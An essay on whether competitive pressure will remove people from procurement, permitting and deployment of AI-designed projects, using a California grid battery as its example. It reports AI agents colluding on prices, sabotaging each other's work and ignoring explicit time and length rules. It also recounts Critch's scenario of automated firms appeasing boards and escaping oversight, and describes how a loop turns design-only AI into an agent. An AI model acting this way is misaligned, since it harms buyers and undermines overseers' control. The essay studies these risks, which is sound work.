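# AI agents in procurement, permitting and deployment, and whether competition will remove the people who do this work

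## The work between a design and its use

Putting a design into use takes procurement (buying the parts and signing the contracts), permitting (asking the authorities for permission) and deployment (installing the result and switching it on). Companies and public bodies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending an email, placing an order or filing a form, as well as producing text. Whether competition will push people out of this work altogether matters to the firms and offices concerned. It also matters for AI safety, because an old proposal in that field relies on those people being there.

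The proposal is to build design-only AI, which produces designs or plans but has no means of carrying them out. An implementer (a person or organisation that turns a design into something real by buying, permitting, building or operating it) has to act on them before anything happens. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, described an early version of this idea in 2011 under the name "tool" AI, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes his description at length. Karnofsky described such software as working in two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given its data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely results, whereas an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it.

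A design-only AI is appealing partly because it lacks the means to act on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the range of actions open to an AI its "affordances", and compares a system with none to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A bad design from such a system remains only a document until somebody builds it. The paper goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would also have no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and its training would not reward it for steering events. A design-only AI could instead have goals and lack only the means to pursue them, in which case safety depends on the people who read its output.

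Those people are fallible. Gwern points out that a plan's summary may leave out the one drawback a human would have cared about, and that users check less as they come to trust the tool. A great deal therefore depends on what people can see and refuse at the human steps, the points between a design and its use where a person must act or agree before work goes on.

### A grid battery, from file to operation

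Suppose a design-only AI has produced the complete design file (drawings, wiring diagram, equipment list and control settings) for a battery on the Californian grid that can deliver 320 megawatts for four hours. Those figures come from a real project, Trolley Pass in San Bernardino County. Its form of contract, the Northern California Power Agency's *Energy Storage Service Agreement*, is public and includes prices. The best guide to who checks what is *EPC Framework for BESS Projects* (Hameed and Træholt, 2025), which follows a one-megawatt battery on the Danish island of Bornholm from feasibility study to commissioning. The order of the steps varies between projects, and on Bornholm the partners chose their supplier before they had any permits.

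The developer's buyers start by asking suppliers for quotations and scoring the replies. Hameed and Træholt list the usual criteria, including technical compliance, delivery time, local support and financial stability. A design file is a poor guide to the last two, but a buyer can learn a lot about both by telephoning a former customer. A buyer can also notice when conditions have changed since the design was finished. Martucci (2026), in *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations*, reported an industry analyst's view that an executive order of 26 August 2026, together with earlier federal measures, would disrupt supplies of batteries and inverters particularly severely. A design file from July might well specify an inverter that a careful buyer would not order in September.

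Hesitation is harmful here because the equipment is scarce. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company president, cites PwC analysts for lead times of up to four years on high-capacity transformers. The Californian utility PG&E told regulators that certain types of circuit breaker could take nearly four years to procure, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Supply Chain Issues Delaying US Grid Batteries' Installation* (2026).

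Before the batteries leave the factory, an inspector may check them. *Critical safety faults found in one in eight BESS at factory stage* (ESS News, 2026) reports that Intertek CEA, an inspection company, found critical safety failures in more than one in eight of the systems it inspected in 2025. Three-quarters of all the defects were in the assembled system rather than the cells. They included coolant leaking from deformed flange plates, smoke and gas sensors with faulty internal wiring, and control units that did not respond correctly when a door alarm went off. Many of these are manufacturing faults that checking the drawings would not reveal. The inspector tells the buyer, and the manufacturer must correct the fault before shipping. Intertek CEA says that none of the systems it inspected shipped with an unresolved critical defect. The company sells these inspections and so has a reason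 to present them as useful, but the faults it describes are specific enough to show what a person on the factory floor contributes.

Meanwhile, lawyers and commercial managers negotiate terms such as how many full charging cycles a day the buyer may demand and the battery's round-trip efficiency, which is the share of the charging energy that comes back out. Storage contracts typically set this efficiency at between 85% and 95%, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Managing Performance Risk in Battery Energy Storage Projects* (2026). The guarantee at Trolley Pass starts slightly lower, at 84.5%, and declines to 80.7% in the twentieth year. An AI can calculate what efficiency to expect, but the two sides have to bargain over who pays when the battery falls short, and either can walk away. Lenders and insurers also have a say, since the contract allows a lender to step in and cure a default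 by the seller, and requires construction insurance before the battery is running.

Delay here also costs the seller money. The power agency would pay a flat $12.71 per kilowatt per month, or about $4.07 million a month for the whole battery, but only once the battery is in service. The seller also posts security of $20 million, rising to $40 million at the start of 2028. Contractors further down the chain face their own penalties. In MinterEllison's *BESS contractual framework diagram*, the battery manufacturer owes damages if delivery or the end of commissioning is late, and the firm building the rest of the plant owes them if practical completion is late. Buyers do use such clauses, or at least threaten to. Energy-Storage.news' *Southern California Edison considers withholding liquidated damages from Ameresco* describes a dispute over three late batteries under a contract worth an estimated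 $1.226 billion.

Permitting involves people who don't work for the developer. If the project needs a major decision from a US federal agency, that agency must review the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Local officials review the building and the fire plan. On Bornholm, review by the municipality and the fire department took roughly four to six months. The developer had to show that noise at the property line would stay below 45 decibels, and a joint site inspection checked that the slabs and drainage matched the approved plans. In Indiana, the state's homeland security department takes 30 days to review the fire and emergency plan, and the utility commission takes 90 to 240 days for its part, according to the Indiana Office of Energy Development's *Battery Development in Indiana* (2025). Kimley-Horn's *What Entitlements and Permitting Experts Understand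 About Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* warns that missing paperwork, such as a fire-test report, can stall the whole application. Neighbours can also object, and Bloomberg Government's *Battery Storage Boom Meets Backlash in Fire-Prone California* (2026) reports that more of them are doing so because they fear fire.

The longest wait is usually for a grid connection. Engineers at the grid operator study how a new plant would affect the network, work out which upgrades it would require and assign the cost. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) tracks this process across the United States. The American Public Power Association, summarising the laboratory's figures of July 2026, puts the median time from request to signed connection agreement at well over three years. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2020, and 13% was running.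 Waits may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years from joining the queue to operation for plants completed in the first half of 2026, compared with 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. An engineer's finding can end a project without anyone formally refusing it. When the New York utility Con Edison began charging developers for certain upgrades, costs rose by an average of $21 million a project, according to a trade group's survey, and the group blames the change for at least 25 cancellations.

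People then build the system and test it. On Bornholm, university engineers ran three full charge and discharge cycles, compared the temperature sensors with their specification and checked that communications switched to the backup fibre in under 200 milliseconds. In the United States, the main fire standard for batteries, NFPA 855, requires the owner to coordinate with the local authority before the site starts operating, according to the trade association SEIA's *BESS Safety Factsheet* (2026). A failed test is most expensive at this stage because the equipment is already paid for and each day of delay costs about $135,000 ($4.07 million a month).

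On the Trolley Pass timetable, construction takes up only the last nine months of the nearly four years between the connection agreement and operation. The timetable has the agreement signed by August 2025, the main equipment procured by December 2027, construction starting in September 2028 and the battery in operation in June 2029.

### Four levels of delegation

It is often hard to tell from a press release how much of this work an AI has taken over, since "AI-powered purchasing" can mean almost anything. It helps to ask what happens to one purchase order. Say the battery needs $30,000 worth of coolant valves.

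| Level | What the AI does with the order | What is left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts | Fills in the order form from the parts list | Chooses the supplier, corrects the form, sends it |
| It recommends and a person decides | Compares quotations and proposes one | Approves or rejects; no order goes out without approval |
| It acts within set limits and refers exceptions | Places the order if the supplier is on an approved list and the price is under $50,000 | Handles whatever falls outside the limits, such as a demand for payment in advance |
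| It acts alone | Finds a supplier, agrees a price, orders and pays | Nothing beforehand; may read the records later |

Ordinary orders stop requiring a human step at the third level, well before the AI acts alone. From that level on, much depends on the limits. A firm can raise the ceiling from $50,000 to $5 million without changing the software or how it describes the system.

The second level also has a weakness. It guarantees a sign-off, meaning a person's formal approval, but not that the person examined the matter. A buyer who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning has signed off on all of them, however little they examined each one.

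### A second AI

None of this requires any change to the AI that designed the battery. Suppose the developer installs a purchasing agent at the third level. The agent reads the equipment list, asks for quotations and orders the valves. The designing AI still can't buy anything itself, but its output now leads to a purchase that no person considered.

If the valves are out of stock, the agent can also report this to the designing AI, get a revised list and order from that. This creates a loop of planning, acting, observing and planning again. Bengio and colleagues describe such a loop as a way to misuse their own Scientist AI. Someone asks it what to do to achieve a goal, acts on the answer, feeds back what happened and asks again. The whole arrangement then behaves as an agent, although the model inside it is not one.

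*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats the same separation as an advantage. In its scheme the predictor stays non-agentic, and any action is taken either by surrounding code that people can audit or by human processes outside the system. Audited code is easier to inspect than learned weights. But for the battery, it matters a great deal whether code or people take the action, and the predictor's design does not settle that. Whether anything happens without a person's agreement depends on the developer, its suppliers and the permit office, and they could stop waiting for that agreement even while the model itself remains unable to act.

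### Competitive pressure

One reason an organisation might remove the person is competitive pressure, meaning that it expects to lose customers, funds, projects or standing if rivals automate and it does not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver of autonomous systems, even though designs without agency are possible.

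For a firm the loss is mostly commercial. A rival that gets quotations in a day may take the next place in the transformer maker's order book, or offer the power agency a lower price. Governments can lose out too, though this is less obvious because someone who needs a building permit usually can't apply to a different town hall. Developers do choose between states, and a state that is slow to approve batteries may lose projects and tax revenue to others. National governments also compare themselves with one another, and Bengio and colleagues describe the competition between countries over AI as military as well as economic.

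The definition depends on what the organisation expects, so the pressure can be real even if the loss never happens. It excludes pressure that no rival causes. For example, a permit office might buy software because it has a thousand files and three staff, or an agency might use AI because its minister ordered it to.

The competitive pressure to remove people also varies between the stages of a battery project. Saving a buyer a week of thought is worth little if the transformer will take four years to arrive anyway. Saving time is worth much more where everybody is waiting for one person, such as a fire officer reviewing a plan or an engineer finishing a connection study. The American Public Power Association notes that many grid operators are already adopting AI and other automation to speed up those studies, but it doesn't specify whether the software drafts, recommends or does more.

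There are three rival predictions about what will happen to the people who do this work. The first is that competition will remove them, because organisations that keep them will lose out to organisations that don't. The second is that institutions will keep them, because laws, lenders, insurers and the public require someone who can refuse and who is accountable for the result. The third is that people will still sign off at every step but stop making the decisions, approving the AI's output without examining it.

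## The case that competition will remove people from this work

The prediction that competition will remove people rests mainly on how slow they are. Gwern makes the argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed, a limit that a competitor without a supervisor doesn't face.

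By the same arithmetic, a week of thought by the grid battery's buyers matters little today because it is about 0.5% of the roughly 200 weeks between the connection agreement and operation. If other improvements reduced everything else to nine weeks, the buyers' week would be a tenth of the total, even though they were working as fast as before. The incentive to remove a person therefore grows as the work around that person speeds up. Gwern adds that a firm may accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

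People can also become the main source of mistakes. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Around the turn of the century, players below grandmaster level contributed a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games, and the human's job became mostly preparing openings. Supervisors also lose skills that they rarely use, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

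Chess is an unusually favourable case for this argument. The rules never change, the program can see the whole board, and a game shows within hours who played better. Comparing quotations for coolant valves is fairly similar to chess, but judging whether a transformer maker will still be in business in four years is much less so, and a buyer may wait years to find out whether the judgement was right.

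Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of many similar systems failing together could slow or even stop the change, but expects the pressure to persist. The essay's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues, contrary to the essay, that narrow AI tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Learning by acting

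The economic argument would hold even if an AI that acts were no more intelligent than one that advises. Gwern argues that the AI that acts will also be more intelligent, and so will produce better designs. One reason is that an AI that can act can also choose not to, so with enough data it should learn to do at least as well as an adviser. Gwern acknowledges that this flexibility can make training much more expensive.

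The more practical reason is that an AI that acts can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the pressure at which a valve starts to leak, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilopascals. If it can only read the results of tests at random pressures, it needs roughly a thousand of them to get within about one kilopascal. If it can choose the pressure for each test, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten tests. Gwern cites the general result that, for simple problems of this kind, choosing the tests cuts the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

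The Go program AlphaGo is Gwern's best-known example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those records.

AlphaGo's practice games had no effect on anything outside the computer, though. A developer could likewise let a design-only AI practise on simulated projects without letting it place real orders. Real actions teach an AI most when results come back quickly and often. A purchasing agent that places hundreds of small orders a week will soon learn which suppliers deliver late, and it can send a trial order to an unfamiliar one. A large battery takes years to build, so an AI that ran the whole project would learn little that a design-only AI couldn't learn from the project's records.

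### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes what competition might do to a whole economy. In his story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build assistants that recommend business decisions, and managers find that they can let the software manage their staff directly. Companies that hold back start to lose ground, so they come under pressure to follow. The most automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively, and they trade more and more with each other. Together, firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing become a "production web" that can keep going without outside input. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers,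 who leave with generous retirement packages.

Up to this point the story could describe a battery project in which software finds the site, orders the transformer and hires the contractor. Critch then takes the story much further. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts do little to stop the companies, because they judge antitrust cases by consumer welfare and the companies' goods are very cheap. The companies' real objectives, which took shape during the software's early training, turn out to be incompatible with human survival. The web gradually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

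Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. The ending is the same each time, and Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does which step. A group walking to a restaurant has both properties. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anyone can walk at the front.

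In Critch's account, competitive pressure keeps the process going by favouring whoever produces faster. If that is right, protecting one job achieves little, because a developer that keeps a person in its purchasing department may find that the manufacturer prefers customers whose software answers at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a paper Critch later wrote with Stuart Russell, in which they state explicitly that firms complete deals faster if they favour partners that have also automated. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says more work is needed to establish what that level would be in any given industry.

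The story shows how such a process could work, but it does not measure how strong the pressure is. It also assumes that any rule that slows the fastest firms will eventually give way. In 2024, Critch nonetheless estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

### Institutions that no longer need people

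Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments and other institutions might let this happen. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them to function. A clerk can question or refuse an order, and a government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably satisfied. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can give less weight to what those citizens want.

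A permit officer has this second kind of influence. An officer who thinks a fire plan is inadequate can hold up a battery project, even if the developer and the mayor are in a hurry. If software approves the plan instead, the town may have the same rules but nobody in a position to refuse.

The paper lists four incentives for firms to hand work over to AI. The first is competitive pressure. Second, AI is easy to copy, whereas a new buyer takes years to train. Third, employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for their staff but face few equivalent costs for AI. Fourth, once firms expect to automate a job, they invest less in training people for it, so fewer capable people are available when firms decide whether to automate.

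Governments have somewhat different reasons for replacing people with AI agents. They compete with other states, but they may also want cheaper administration, or officials who don't take bribes or build up power of their own. Only the rivalry with other states counts as competitive pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more firms lose by complying, the harder they will try to get around the laws. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it while people keep their votes and formal authority.

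Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicts in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, while others will become "agent-only" because agents win on speed or cost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, so a buyer might first lose the job to a colleague with better software.

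Anthropic sells AI agents, which gives it a reason to expect them to win, but its own experiments show how badly they can behave together. In one, researchers put three to eight agents in a pricing game and had each maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. In another experiment, three copies of the same model received conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same software. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work, although 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

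Buyers would have good reason to worry about collusion between suppliers' agents, but the suppliers would profit from it, so it wouldn't discourage them from using agents. The sabotage is a better reason for firms to wait, though the newer model's results suggest it may not remain one for long.

### How quickly an advantage adds up

A firm that removes people may grow faster than one that keeps them, and a simple model shows how quickly this would matter. Suppose that two firms share a market and each grows at a steady, continuously compounded rate. Let g be the difference between their growth rates. After t years, the ratio of the faster firm's sales to the slower firm's (the odds between them) is:

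odds after t years = odds at the start × exp(gt)

If the firms start with equal shares, the ratio reaches two to one when exp(gt) = 2, which happens after ln(2)/g years, or about 0.69/g.

| Growth advantage | Time for equal firms to reach two to one | Faster firm's share after ten years, from equal shares | Time for a new firm to go from 1% of the market to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 35 years | 55% | 230 years |
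| 5 points a year | 14 years | 62% | 92 years |
| 20 points a year | 3.5 years | 88% | 23 years |

A developer that keeps its human buyers has decades to change its mind if its disadvantage is 2 points. If the disadvantage is 20 points, it could be half the size of its rival before a transformer it orders today arrives.

The slower firm will probably not wait that long. If it copies its rival after two years, a 20-point advantage will have moved market shares only from 50–50 to about 60–40. Both firms survive, but the slower firm's buyers still lose their jobs. Competition can therefore remove people from an entire industry while market shares stay fairly steady.

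The formula and Amdahl's law are arithmetic, but the outcome depends on empirical premises. The most important is the size of g. Saving one week in 200 lets a firm complete about 0.5% more projects in the same time, but that is a one-time gain. To grow faster every year, the firm needs further gains, perhaps from reinvesting its extra profits or removing more people. Measured gains from adopting AI are only a rough guide to g, since they may come from software that drafts or recommends and leaves the person in place. The outcome also depends on whether agents make fewer expensive mistakes than the people they replace, whether customers and lenders will accept a process without a person in it, whether the law will allow one, and how slowly the technology will spread.

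### Aligned firms can automate too

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the best-known objection to Critch's story in the comments under Critch's post. The companies in the story get their speed from automation. A firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could automate just as fully, so competition gives no obvious advantage to AI that is indifferent to people. The shareholders would keep receiving profits and could spend them on protecting farmland and drinking water. Christiano concluded that the companies do harm because their AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its owners want.

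Looking after people still costs something, because money spent on their needs can't be invested. Christiano argued that this disadvantage is tiny. By his estimate, an investor who saves 95% of income while the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth in the time it took the economy to grow 10,000-fold.

Under the simplest assumptions, the fall is even smaller. If everybody earns the same return r and reinvests whatever they save, average wealth grows at a rate of 0.99r and the investor's at 0.95r. When the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, the investor's wealth has grown by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the investor's share has fallen by 31%. The economy would have to grow by a factor of about 28 million to halve that share. With a return of 10% a year, the bigger savers' wealth grows only 0.4 points faster, and the odds would take more than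 170 years to double.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He was concerned about the early stages, and gave the example of an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. These meetings keep the company close to what the board wants, but they take time. The board sees rivals moving faster and tells the AI to consult it less often. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy for the moment while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

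The savings example also leaves out delay, the burden that matters most in procurement and permitting. A rich automated economy would have plenty of money to feed people and pay them dividends, but keeping a human step takes time. A fire officer who needs a month to review a plan holds up the project for a month, however wealthy the developer is.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises similar objections to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He argues that people would still own the companies and could tax anything that AI earned. The people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Kulveit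 replied that formal power can outlive real power. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has very little say over them.

These objections don't imply that people will keep the work. Christiano assumes that even the aligned firm will be fully automated. Davidson expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and would welcome that if the AI were aligned. They disagree with Critch and Kulveit about whether people would still be in charge afterwards and still benefit.

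Supporters of design-only AI rely on people to examine its output. If an AI purchasing agent replaces the buyer, safety depends on whether that agent is aligned, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by limiting AI to design.

### Public opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, challenges the prediction more directly. He argues that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that strengthens the trend, and treat the public as onlookers. In the past, people have fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to move at different speeds, because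 the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

In the market model, such opposition would reduce g, and a law or union agreement that bound every firm could bring it to zero. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such laws, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. The historical examples are inconclusive. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

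Opposition would probably also vary between project stages. Neighbours who already fear a battery fire are likely to object if they hear that no official has read the fire plan, but hardly anyone outside the company will notice that software now orders the coolant valves.

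## The case that people will keep this work

People may keep much of this work even if nobody fights for it, because organisations change far more slowly than the technology they use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both transformed the economy. They expect AI to transform it too, over decades, with people and organisations still in control.

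### Why adoption takes so long

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and adoption of AI. Researchers develop a new capability, companies build products that use it, some people and firms start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work to get the full benefit. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give an example from programming. The language model is the capability, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and most of the economic effect comes only with the last one.

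Suppose a new model can compare quotations for the grid battery as well as a good buyer. A software company would still have to connect it to the developer's accounts and supplier records. The developer might try it on coolant valves for a year before trusting it with inverters. It would then have to rewrite its approval rules, change what its buyers do and explain the new arrangement to its lender. A better model might shorten the trial, but it would do little to speed up the other steps.

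The essay's main historical example is the electric factory, taken from Paul David's work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to experiment, industry by industry, to find out what worked.

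AI also has to learn each job, and it learns slowly where mistakes can do serious damage. The AI program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Office work is also hard to learn because much of what an organisation's staff know is not written down. A buyer may know, for example, that one supplier always delivers two months late. Firms may also refuse to share their records with AI companies, so an agent that has learned about one developer's suppliers may have to start again at the next developer.

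Some 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years, which seems to contradict the case for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the figures don't measure how many hours people spend using either. The second point is stronger for procurement, because a buyer who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as an adopter.

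### Control without approving every order

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to keep approving every decision. They argue that if a person has to review each action an AI takes, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the reviewer either starts approving actions without properly checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They are therefore nearly as pessimistic as Gwern about the second level of delegation, where the AI recommends and a person decides.

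They expect people to keep control by other means, many of which come from safety engineering and computer security. The battery developer could let its purchasing agent order from a list of approved suppliers but give it no way to change the list. An automatic cut-off could stop all orders if a day's spending reached twice the usual amount, and an auditor could review a sample of orders every month. This is the third level of delegation, in which people set the limits and watch how the agent behaves.

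The essay predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control, together with specifying what the AI should do. It also quotes Karen Levy, who describes how truck drivers inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. She expects automation to reach these tasks much later than motorway driving. A buyer's job is similarly mixed. Software can compare quotations, but the buyer also visits factories and calms down suppliers who haven't been paid.

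This form of control is weaker than it sounds for design-only AI. An auditor who samples one order in fifty will probably notice a supplier that regularly overcharges, but has a 98% chance of missing a single order for a part that makes the battery dangerous. The safety argument depends on someone who can refuse a particular design before anyone builds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of review to keep only a limited role.

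Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms won't abandon control altogether, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber took a notoriously lax approach and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these commercial results, but four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are too few to establish that.

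They acknowledge that social media went differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell which company is responsible, but it is very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Competition pushed social media companies towards more aggressive algorithms. Procurement and permitting include both kinds of case. A battery fire would bring investigators to the site within hours. If an agent pays 3% too much for switchgear, or a slightly worse supplier wins the contract, the developer may never find out, so the market would do little to punish poor control.

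### What changed in 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan kept the central claim of Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They put more weight on how capable AI may become. They expect rapid improvement to continue and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. The 2025 essay had discussed such automation mainly to explain why a sudden jump was unlikely.

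The "quadrant" in the title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. People who want to protect existing professions and procedures score the opposite way, and the article criticises them for treating present institutions as fixed. It places its own authors high on both.

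Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as their example. They accept that AI may find promising drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, and they ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Someone applying the same reasoning to a battery would ask which parts of the fire officer's month-long review the town needs. Their case for people keeping the work is therefore a forecast about speed. It doesn't commit them to defending every human step, and they would presumably be glad to see some steps go.

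### Why the last human step becomes more valuable

Economists have a related argument that would hold even if organisations moved quickly. It applies to steps that are complements, meaning each is worth more when the others go well. For example, a battery project earns nothing unless it has both a battery and a permit.

Suppose the project has ten consecutive steps of 20 weeks each, 200 weeks in total. If AI makes nine of them instant, the project still takes 20 weeks, and improving the nine automated steps further can't shorten it. Say the remaining step is the fire officer's review. Doubling the officer's speed would have cut the original project's length by 5%, but would now cut it by half. When steps run at the same time, as permitting and the wait for a transformer can, speeding up the shorter one saves no time.

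A similar argument applies to quality. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a project is:

expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

Here V is the value if everything works, and each q is the chance that a given step goes right. The chances multiply, so one failed step can ruin the result even if the other nine succeed. Suppose V is $100 million, AI does nine steps, and a person does the tenth with a 95% chance of getting it right.

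| Reliability of each automated step | Chance that the whole project works | Value of one more percentage point of reliability from the person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | $0.39 million |
| 95% | 60% | $0.63 million |
| 99% | 87% | $0.91 million |

A careful person at the remaining step is worth more when the automated steps are more reliable, so automation can raise the pay of the people it leaves in place. Unreliable automation has the opposite effect, because mistakes in the automated steps often waste that person's good work. Mistakes do less damage in real projects than in the formula, because people catch and repair many of them along the way.

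This is close to the arithmetic behind Gwern's prediction that competition will remove people. When everything else is waiting on one person, the developer has more reason to pay that person well, but also more reason to replace them. The choice depends on how much better and how much slower the person is than the AI. In the bottom row of the table, replacing the person with an AI that gets the step right 90% of the time would cost about $4.6 million in expected value. If the AI also brought the battery into service a month earlier, the developer would gain about $4.07 million at Trolley Pass prices, so keeping the person would still be slightly better. If the AI saved two months, replacing the person would be better. The bottleneck argument therefore supports keeping people only where AI is clearly worse at the remaining step, or where somebody else insists on a person.

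### Tasks with no answer key

Whether such steps exist depends on what AI is still bad at. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Much battery paperwork is easy to verify. Software can check whether a predicted noise level is below 45 decibels or whether a quotation covers every item on the parts list. It is much harder to check a judgement that a supplier is trustworthy, or that neighbours will accept a site if the developer moves the fence.

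The group's own evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

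The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and describes its findings in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, and when reviews by other AI tools identified real problems, they mostly added caveats. They also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time and how long the paper could be. That last failure matters to a firm that wants an agent to buy within limits, though the firm can enforce a spending ceiling in the payment system instead of relying on the agent to respect it.

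Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The team adds that its leaders are known for their views on this subject and that it recruited collaborators who disagreed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a broader test on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

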